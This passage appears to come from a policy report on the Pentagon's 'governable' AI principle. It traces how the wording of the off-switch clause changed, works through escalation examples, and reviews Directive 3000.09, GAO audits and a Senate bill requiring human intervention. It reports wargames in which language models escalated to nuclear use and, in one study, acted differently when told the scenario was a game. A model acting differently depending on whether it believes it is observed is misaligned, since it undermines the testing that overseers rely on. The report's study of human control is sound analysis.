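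The United States and Bahrain led the technical group, which covered well-defined uses, testing and the safeguards in paragraph J. This group was best placed to settle which safeguards suit which systems, and so whether an armed drone must have an off switch. It was to gather ideas for a second full meeting in 2025.

That meeting doesn't appear to have taken place. Just Security reported in February 2026 that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written the same month, refers to the Declaration's work on helping other militaries as "previously done" and suggests that the summit series that met in Seoul could take it over.

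Neither account reports a formal withdrawal, so the United States seems to remain an endorser of a text it no longer promotes. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN secretary-general's June 2025 report on military AI still listed the Declaration among current initiatives, but also noted a concern that such efforts outside the UN could fragment the discussion.

The United States also voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2025, after supporting the previous year's version. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi also opposed. In its explanation, quoted by Just Security, the United States warned against "creating a global governance regime" for the technology. A government could hold that view and still want every drone to have an off switch. But the view makes an American effort to revive the Declaration's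 working groups very unlikely, even though those groups would have no governing power.

The summit series that began in The Hague, where the United States presented the February 2023 text, continued in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About a third of the countries there agreed to the closing declaration, and the United States and China opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number of endorsers has since grown from 35 to 45, according to the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The list includes Norway and the Philippines, which Depp had named as top priorities for Washington to recruit to the Political Declaration.

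## Do the later texts still cover unintended escalation?

The later texts still cover escalation caused by a system fault, because it counts as "unintended behavior". They probably don't cover cases where two opposing systems both work as designed and provoke each other into stronger and stronger responses. The board's 2019 text had the same gap, but the word "escalatory" gave engineers a reason to look for such cases.

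### What the deleted word did

The argument that the later texts still cover unintended escalation rests on the words "or other" in the Defense Innovation Board's version, which already extended the clause to every kind of unintended behavior. If an uncrewed patrol boat rams a foreign coast guard ship because its software misjudged the distance, that is a reason to intervene under every version of the clause.

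Cutting "escalatory" had an advantage, because the clause also applies to systems such as payroll software, which are unlikely to escalate a conflict, and readers can mistake a single example for the whole rule. Klare did something like this in December 2019, when he described the final text as covering systems that "demonstrate escalatory behavior" and left out "or other".

But Klare's slip also suggests that naming a hazard helps people notice it. He wrote that the governable principle was "of particular concern to the arms control community" because it affects whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, especially a nuclear one. When he covered the Pentagon's version five months later, he said it addressed unintended and possibly lethal action by autonomous systems, and didn't mention escalation. One short news article is weak evidence, but an arms control specialist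 is the reader most likely to have remembered the connection. AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints the Pentagon's wording, so someone who learned the principles there would find no hint of escalation in the governable clause.

The word also mattered for testing. Nobody can test for "unintended behavior" in general, so a test team has to list particular things that could go wrong, and it will probably start with any named in the requirement. Escalation also needs a different kind of test. The team can send the patrol boat past a buoy to check whether it misjudges distances, but to check whether it escalates, they need a second boat that reacts to it. If the requirement mentions only unintended behavior, the team can more easily leave out the test with the second boat.

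The deletion therefore left the scope of the clause unchanged but removed a useful reminder to consider escalation. The loss was probably modest, since a careful team would consider it anyway, but the Pentagon needed only three words to keep the reminder.

### Escalation when nothing is broken

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation, accidental and inadvertent. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended, such as the patrol boat ramming the ship. Inadvertent escalation starts when one side does something deliberately but doesn't mean it to be escalatory. The disengagement clause covers accidental escalation well but inadvertent escalation badly, because the trigger for stopping in every version is unintended behavior by a system, and in inadvertent escalation the system behaves as intended.

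Sacks, a captain in the Marine Corps Reserve, describes a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that attack any foreign craft within a set distance. The defender warns the other side, hoping to keep it away. In one scenario, the weapons are reliable, but the defender doesn't convey the warning convincingly. If the other side's crewed ships then come within that distance, the weapons will fire as their programmers intended, and the two countries may be at war.

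An operator's switch would still help here, because it works whatever the reason for pressing it. A switch that engineers installed in case of malfunctions could also call off a blockade that was working as designed. Automatic stops are more of a problem, because makers who took the clause literally would have programmed them to respond only to faults.

The 2019 wording could be read in a way that avoids this problem. "Unintended escalatory behavior" could mean behavior whose escalatory *effect* nobody intended, which would include the blockade. The reading is strained, because "unintended" would then mean one thing before "escalatory" and another before "other behavior". But an engineer who wanted to add an escalation monitor could have cited it, and the later texts don't offer even that much support.

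*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that escalation can emerge from interactions among automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, even if no AI decides to start a conflict. Safeguards therefore have to address those interactions, but the disengagement clause addresses only the systems' own behavior.

### Sixty seconds of jamming

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Two countries have automatic radio jammers on opposite sides of a border. Each jammer responds to the other's jamming at 1.2 times the power. Their designers hoped a slightly stronger reply would discourage the other side without provoking it. The first burst is 10 watts, and the jammers then take turns, with one response every 2 seconds.

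After *n* responses, the power is 1.2ⁿ times the starting level.

| Responses | Time | Multiple of the start | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 seconds | 1 | 10 watts |
| 5 | 10 seconds | 2.5 | 25 watts |
| 9 | 18 seconds | 5.2 | 52 watts |
| 15 | 30 seconds | 15 | 154 watts |
| 30 | 60 seconds | 237 | 2,374 watts |

After a minute, with each jammer still operating within its rule, the jamming is 237 times as strong as when it began and might be interfering with airliners and ambulances.

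The 2,374 watts can reasonably be read as unintended behavior, since no designer wanted it, and an operator who saw the number would surely act on it. But an automatic monitor that checked only for faults would measure each response at 1.2 times the last and do nothing, as with the drone and the air defense at the border.

A monitor that measured the overall level, like the stock market circuit breakers that the board cited, would do much better. If it cut the jammer off above 5 times the starting level, it would act after 9 responses, or 18 seconds. An operator who needed a minute to understand what was happening and press a switch would act when the level was 237 times the starting level.

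The word "automated" was useful in cases like this. The 2019 text didn't require an automatic stop and the later texts don't prohibit one, so the Pentagon removed only a reminder that a machine may have to do the stopping. How much that matters depends on how quickly the systems respond. If the jammers responded every 2 minutes instead of every 2 seconds, the level would take 18 minutes to pass the same threshold, and an operator would have plenty of time to intervene.

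Engineers couldn't find the problem by studying only their own jammer, because the result depends on both jammers' rules. If the other side's jammer answered at 0.8 times the power instead of 1.2, each pair of responses would multiply the power by 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8), and the exchange would slowly die out. Since the opponent is unlikely to reveal its jammer's settings, the engineers would have to test against a range of possible settings. The board had doubted that the Pentagon could fully test even its own connected systems.

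The example makes the automatic stop look better than it is, because it leaves out false alarms. Heavy jamming might be the start of a real attack, and the monitor would then switch off the jammer just when its owner needed it. An enemy who learned the threshold could also push the jamming level past it on purpose. To reduce false alarms, engineers could raise the threshold to 20 times the starting level, but the monitor would then take 34 seconds to act. Lowering it to twice the starting level would cut that to 8 seconds but cause more false alarms.

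Switching off only your own defense can also be dangerous. In the example, if one jammer stops, the other has nothing to respond to and the exchange ends, but a real opponent might keep jamming or attack. If the system were shooting down missiles aimed at a ship, switching it off could let a missile sink the ship.

One side could take the milder option of answering at 0.8 times the power. If the other side kept to its rule, the level would fall by nearly half over the next minute, and neither side would have to go silent. NATO's "take steps" and the November text's "respond" describe this better than the Pentagon's wording, because it is hardly "disengagement".

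### Do "unintended consequences" close the gap?

The best reply to all this is that the later texts from the Pentagon and NATO, and both versions of the Political Declaration, cover more than behavior, because they also include the ability to detect and avoid "unintended consequences". The 2,374 watts are an unintended consequence even if every response was intended, and so is a war that starts when a blockade works properly. An engineer could reasonably cite this phrase to justify a monitor that measures the overall level. You could even argue that the ability to avoid consequences includes the ability to stop, since a jammer can't avoid a consequence already under way without stopping.

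The phrase does support detecting the spiral and designing the jammer so that one is less likely to start. The argument that it also covers stopping one is weaker, because each text lists stopping, or responding, as a separate ability triggered by unintended behavior. If "avoid" already included stopping, the rest of the sentence would be largely unnecessary.

A contractor could therefore deliver a jammer with a monitor that detects the spiral and alerts an operator but can't stop it. In the example, the alarm sounds after 18 seconds. If the operator takes another minute to stop it, the jamming will have reached about 1,200 times its starting level.

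The U.S. State Department's November text is the weakest on this point. It lists both abilities as examples of safeguards against "risks of failures in military AI capabilities", which may not cover two jammers that work as designed, since neither has clearly failed. The February clause, as reprinted by Inside Unmanned Systems, mentioned failures only in connection with other safeguards, so the ability to detect consequences wasn't tied to them. The November text also drops February's statement on human control over nuclear weapons, which would have covered the worst kind of escalation.

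Adding "or contribute to unintended consequences" after "unintended behavior" would have closed most of the gap. Engineers would still have had to decide which consequences justified stopping a system, but the wording would clearly have covered a jammer that was only following its rule.

### What wargames have found

In a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organization RAND, players used AI and autonomous systems in a conflict. The report says that the systems' speed "did lead to inadvertent escalation". The players also used different autonomy settings to signal resolve. Sacks explains that switching a weapon to autonomous operation can make a threat more convincing because it takes the decision to fire out of human hands. This gives commanders a reason not to want an off switch, or at least to hide from the enemy that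 they have one.

RAND describes its report as exploratory. The game shows that fast systems can cause inadvertent escalation, but we can't infer from it how often they would do so in a real conflict.

A newer and much larger set of games tested how AI models make decisions rather than how fast they act. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000.

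At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions or forms of surrender. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The pairing mattered a great deal, as it did with the jammers. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of a crisis over an alliance without going beyond nuclear signaling, which scores 125. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same crisis, the game reached 575, well above the 450 at which Payne counts tactical nuclear use. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself in that crisis would have thought it quite safe.

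GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline, where its median peak was 900, than in games without one, where it was 175. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result illustrates why testers benefit from an explicit instruction to look for escalation, since a model can appear restrained until someone puts it under pressure.

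Payne's games also included accidents, which are close to the unintended escalation that the disengagement clause was written to address. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew the change was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. A perfect accident detector would have prevented those two wars, but GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. If someone had canceled only the accident, that campaign would still have gone ahead.

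These results don't measure how often real military systems would escalate. Payne says 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding, and that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model playing a president is also very different from a jammer or an air-defense battery. The games had turns rather than a clock, so they can't show whether an operator would have had time to intervene.

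The scoring may also have encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, which rewarded a model for going further than its opponent. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, includes "escalation-through-adjudication" in a list of five ways that wargames with language models can fail. Adjudication means deciding the results of the players' moves, and in Payne's games fixed rules did most of it.

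*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment in which five language models made military and foreign policy decisions for their countries, and a separately prompted model generated the consequences. All five showed initial escalation, though peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. Some of the escalation could have come from the model that generated the consequences.

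Telling a model that it is playing a game can also change what it does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model that chooses to launch in a wargame might therefore refuse if asked plainly in a real command system.

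Wargames also give human players an unrealistically strong bias toward action, and they normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables, according to commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication. These limits are a reason for caution about RAND's result too. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They concluded that we don't yet know where AI escalation comes from.

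These limits do not show that real systems are safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. In 2020, the same year the Pentagon removed the word "escalatory" from the clause, RAND recommended that planners evaluate "the escalatory potential of new systems".

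## Does the principle bind anyone, and is it followed?

The governable principle binds people inside the Pentagon as internal policy, most strongly where the AI is part of a weapon. Congress has not made it law. It is hard to tell whether the department follows the principle. Auditors found in October 2026 that much of the work of putting the AI principles into practice was unfinished, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether the department can stop its AI systems.

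NATO members and the states that endorsed the Political Declaration each decide for themselves what their version of the principle requires, so the Pentagon comes closest to treating the disengagement clause as a rule and checking whether it is followed.

### Weapons had stopping rules first

The Pentagon had rules on stopping weapons seven years before the Defense Innovation Board wrote its principle. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, the Pentagon issued DoD Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012 to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or things that commanders didn't mean to target.

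The 2012 directive already contained two rules on stopping a weapon. If the weapon couldn't complete an attack in the time its commander intended, it had to end the attack or seek operator input before continuing. A weapon's controls also had to provide trained operators with clear procedures for deactivating its functions.

The Department of Defense issued further versions in May 2017 and January 2023. The 2023 version keeps both rules and widens the first, so that a weapon must also stay within a geographic area and other limits that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". The board had wanted a system that left its domain of use to do much the same.

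This rule is better drafted than the disengagement clause. Its trigger is a limit set in advance, which engineers can program, whereas "unintended behavior" has to be recognizable before anyone can act on it. The rule also specifies who acts, since either the weapon stops itself or an operator decides. The weapons policy therefore keeps something like "human or automated", even though the department cut that phrase from the principle.

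The definition of an autonomous weapon also lost the word "human", changing from "a human operator" in the 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, to "an operator" in 2023. But "operator" still means a person, because the 2023 glossary defines it as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". A similar glossary entry could have made up for the word's removal from the 2020 principle.

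### What the 2023 revision added, and what it leaves out

The 2023 directive repeats all five AI principles and requires AI in weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to be consistent with them. The requirement applies to the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands.

It also requires most new autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Before development, the officials must verify that there are plans to follow the AI principles. Before the weapon enters service, they must verify that its use of AI will be consistent with the principles and, separately, that operators have clear procedures for deactivating functions. The deactivation requirement is much easier to check than consistency with the principles, because an official can ask to see the procedures.

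Even so, the directive doesn't require operators to be able to stop every weapon during an attack. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes those that operators can override but "is not limited to" them. A missile that nobody can recall after launch could therefore pass the review, and its deactivation procedure might cover only what the crew does before launch.

The directive does give makers a sensible incentive to include an override, because some defensive weapons skip the senior review if an operator can intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive doesn't mention escalation, however, and it also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. This second exemption is less reassuring because it probably covers the automatic radio jammers whose exchange grew 237-fold in a minute.

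| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that selects its own targets | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's missile defense that an operator can override | Yes | No |
| Automatic radio jammer | Probably | Probably not |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Disputed | Probably not |
| Unarmed drone that counts trucks | No | No |
| Software that defends a network by itself | No | No |
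| Payroll program | No | No |

The 2020 principle still applies to the last three, but this directive's reviewers don't check compliance with it. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office behind the revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

Targeting software is the most important gray area. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. If software that proposes targets at that rate develops a fault, the off switch needs to be on the software rather than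 on each missile.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits but turned a vague review process into one officials could follow.

Outsiders can't see whether officials follow it. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review, and a Pentagon official declined in January 2023 to comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. We therefore don't know whether the department has ever rejected a weapon because operators couldn't stop it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the design rules or the AI principles.

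### What a tester would have to measure

The 2023 directive requires two offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI principles: the research and engineering office and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced Jack Shanahan's Joint AI Center in 2022. The department probably would not have asked for these requirements if testers could already work from the principles as written.

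The department had started on this in 2022 with its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which contains 64 lines of effort, according to GAO. The CDAO writes guidance, and the services and agencies carry out most of the work. The plan groups its tasks under six "tenets" from the 2021 memorandum, such as warfighter trust and requirements validation, rather than under the five principles. This makes "governable" hard to trace, because the work of making a system stoppable is spread across requirements, testing and training.

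In November 2023 the CDAO added an online toolkit to help project teams apply the principles to their own systems. But no general toolkit can set the thresholds each system must meet to pass, because an armed drone, for example, has to stop much faster than a payroll program.

For an armed drone that must stay inside a marked area, a useful test would have to measure at least these things:

| Measure | What the testers would do |
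|---|---|
| Time to detect | Steer the drone over the boundary and time how long it takes to raise an alarm |
| Time to stop | Time how long it takes from the alarm until the drone can no longer attack |
| Behavior when communications fail | Cut the radio link at different points in an attack |
| State afterwards | Record where the drone goes, whether it is still armed and whether it can resume by itself |

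The first two measures add together. Suppose the drone flies at 40 meters per second, takes 3 seconds to detect that it has crossed a boundary and takes 2 seconds to carry out a stop command. If an operator needs 20 seconds to understand the alarm and respond, the drone travels 1,000 meters (25 × 40) past the boundary before it stops. With an automatic stop, it travels 200 meters (5 × 40). If a village lies 500 meters past the boundary, only the automatic stop halts the drone before it gets there. The disengagement clause allows either method, so the choice between them has to be based on a test like this.

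The radio test would expose a gap in the directive. A drone that has strayed outside its limits and lost its link must end the attack because it can't get operator input. But if it loses the link while still inside its limits, it may continue, because the rule applies only when it can't complete the attack as intended. In 2019, the Arms Control Association asked the board for weapons that disarm or return whenever they lose contact, and the directive still doesn't require that.

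A drone's state after it breaks off an attack matters because the drone may still be armed and circling, and its operator may not know whether the command to stop got through. The directive helps the operator find out by requiring "transparent feedback on system status".

One successful stop also proves little about whether a system has the *reliable* means of deactivation that Danny Hillis had wanted. To be 95% confident that a switch fails less than once in 100 uses, testers would need about 300 stops in a row without a failure, because a switch that failed 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing that test. Running that many trials is easy in a simulator but very expensive with live drones.

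The directive sets no such numbers. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". A single policy covering every weapon could hardly be more specific, but someone has to set the figures for each one.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy ignored the 2020 principles without repealing or replacing them. In the six-page memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) said it aimed to become an "AI-first" fighting force and explained what it now meant by "Responsible AI", under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

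The explanation mainly bars the department from using models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and requires it to use models free of supplier usage policies that could limit lawful military uses. Neither requirement is about stopping a system that misbehaves.

The principles therefore formally remain in force. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the department carries out its AI principles, and the only published version of Directive 3000.09 still contains them. Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. That could affect the equitable principle, but nothing in the governable principle conflicts with his orders, because a department can want no outside limits on how it uses AI and still want to be able to switch it off.

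The greater danger to the principle is how the memorandum treats delay. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Neither the governable principle nor Directive 3000.09 is in a statute. It isn't public whether the board has waived either one. The memorandum also calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for 300 trials of a model.

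Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, so imperfect alignment is roughly the "unintended behavior" in the disengagement clause. If the department accepts more of it, it has a greater need for a dependable way to stop its systems.

### The update that was due in September

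On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The department doesn't appear to have published the new version.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also contains a requirement similar to the governable principle. All AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed".

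The president's definition covers far more systems than the weapons directive does, and monitoring "outcomes" as well as operation could reveal a problem between two jammers that are both working as designed. But it is weaker than NATO's text on stopping a system. NATO's text at least gave disengagement and deactivation as examples of the steps to take. Under the president's definition, an agency could count a warning label as corrective action without building an off switch.

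The order is much firmer about preventing outsiders from stopping a system. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on. The background is probably the February dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* mentions.

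The worry is reasonable, since the wrong person could use an off switch against the system's owner. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault and no longer be able to shut the system down, so the department needs its own people who can do so quickly.

As with the 2020 principle, no one outside the government can enforce the order. Its last section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

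### What the auditors found

GAO's October report is the best evidence on whether the department carries out its AI principles, but most of it concerns Responsible AI in general. The auditors surveyed officials and reviewed documents, which can show whether anyone is paying attention to the principles but not how many of the department's 378 reported AI uses can be shut off.

The general findings are poor. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions, which include an AI ethicist, by February 2026, and that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April. The CDAO told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the audit. The office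 had also moved down a level in August 2025, and its head now reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary.

The Responsible AI Working Council, which had to produce the first plans under the 2021 memorandum, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that working together would have helped solve. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

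Vacancies at the CDAO affect the work of turning "governable" into something a tester can check, which is partly that office's job. They don't mean that drones lack a way to be shut down. The services build and buy most systems, and an engineer may include a shutdown command because it is good engineering practice.

The findings closest to the governable principle come from GAO's survey of ten parts of the department, each answering about one AI use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. This bears directly on the duty to detect unintended consequences, because people won't stop a system over errors they haven't noticed. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. This is harder to interpret, since a requirement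 for an emergency stop might appear under ordinary safety rules.

Other answers also suggest problems with detection. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models didn't reveal enough about their data or algorithms, and that the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. But nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. GAO cautions that the ten cases don't represent the whole department.

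GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed to both in an email but may be slow to act, judging by its record on earlier advice. GAO had previously asked for a timeline for defining who belongs to the AI workforce. The department partly agreed, said it needed more money, and had given no further update by September 2025.

### A bill that would require a way to stop

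The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a law requiring that people be able to stop military AI systems. Its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill, the annual act that sets military policy, would require autonomous weapons and related AI systems to allow supervision by human operators, include "methods for intervention or termination" and have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

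This is much closer to what Hillis asked for in 2019 than any version of the governable principle. An armed drone with an automatic cut-out but no way for a person to take over would fail the manual-control rule. The rule could also be difficult to meet for a missile in its last seconds of flight, the kind of case that had made the board cautious.

The draft would also help with enforcement. It would write the existing weapons review into law and create a repository of system failures, "unintended behavior" and near misses, which would finally make it possible to count how often the behavior that triggers the clause occurs. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a subject that the Political Declaration dropped in November 2023. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds, would have to check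 that the systems work against realistic enemies.

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June (Breaking Defense, 2026). Its Republican majority had accepted language that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee had approved its own version six days earlier, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

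The Senate bill then stalled. According to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a vote on 14 July to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and the Senate returned to the question on 27 July. The act doesn't appear to have become law by early December, so the stopping rules are still a proposal, and the two chambers could change or drop them when they agree on a final text.

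### Is policy enough?

The Pentagon says existing rules suffice. An official told NOTUS in June that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong, or at best very loosely worded, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets up a procedure for approving such weapons.

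Horowitz makes a better case. He told NOTUS he wasn't very worried about the coming update, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in its weapons. Soldiers have an obvious interest in not fielding a drone that might attack them. Owen Daniels of CSET similarly told Oliverio that responsible AI should be thought of as "the same as operationally effective AI".

This works well for frequent failures that hurt the user, but less well for failures that are rare or hurt people in another country. A commander who has never seen a drone do something unintended may also regard the switch, the tests and the extra radio equipment as burdens with no benefit.

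Another difficulty, which Republican Senator Mike Rounds raised, is that any AI policy may be out of date within six months. He is right about the technical details, but Congress could require by law that a person be able to intervene, and leave those details to a directive that the Pentagon already has to review every year.

Supporters of legislation want more than the ability to switch a system off. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the Senate provisions, says that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urges Congress to put robust safeguards into the 2027 act. Horowitz also sees a role for Congress in requiring by law that people remain central to decisions about using force.

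The best argument for a law in 2026 is the Barrier Removal Board. An official in a hurry could use the board to waive the governable principle, but not a requirement passed by Congress that AI systems can be stopped. A court might never hear a case about such a statute, but Congress could demand records, question officials and withhold money. Those powers have little effect when the department wrote the rule itself and may waive it.

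Requiring a switch before a purchase is also cheaper than adding one afterwards. The Pentagon plans to have its new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, and the command is to build up large numbers of inexpensive uncrewed systems (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress waits until after that date, it may have to decide what to do about thousands of drones the department has already bought.
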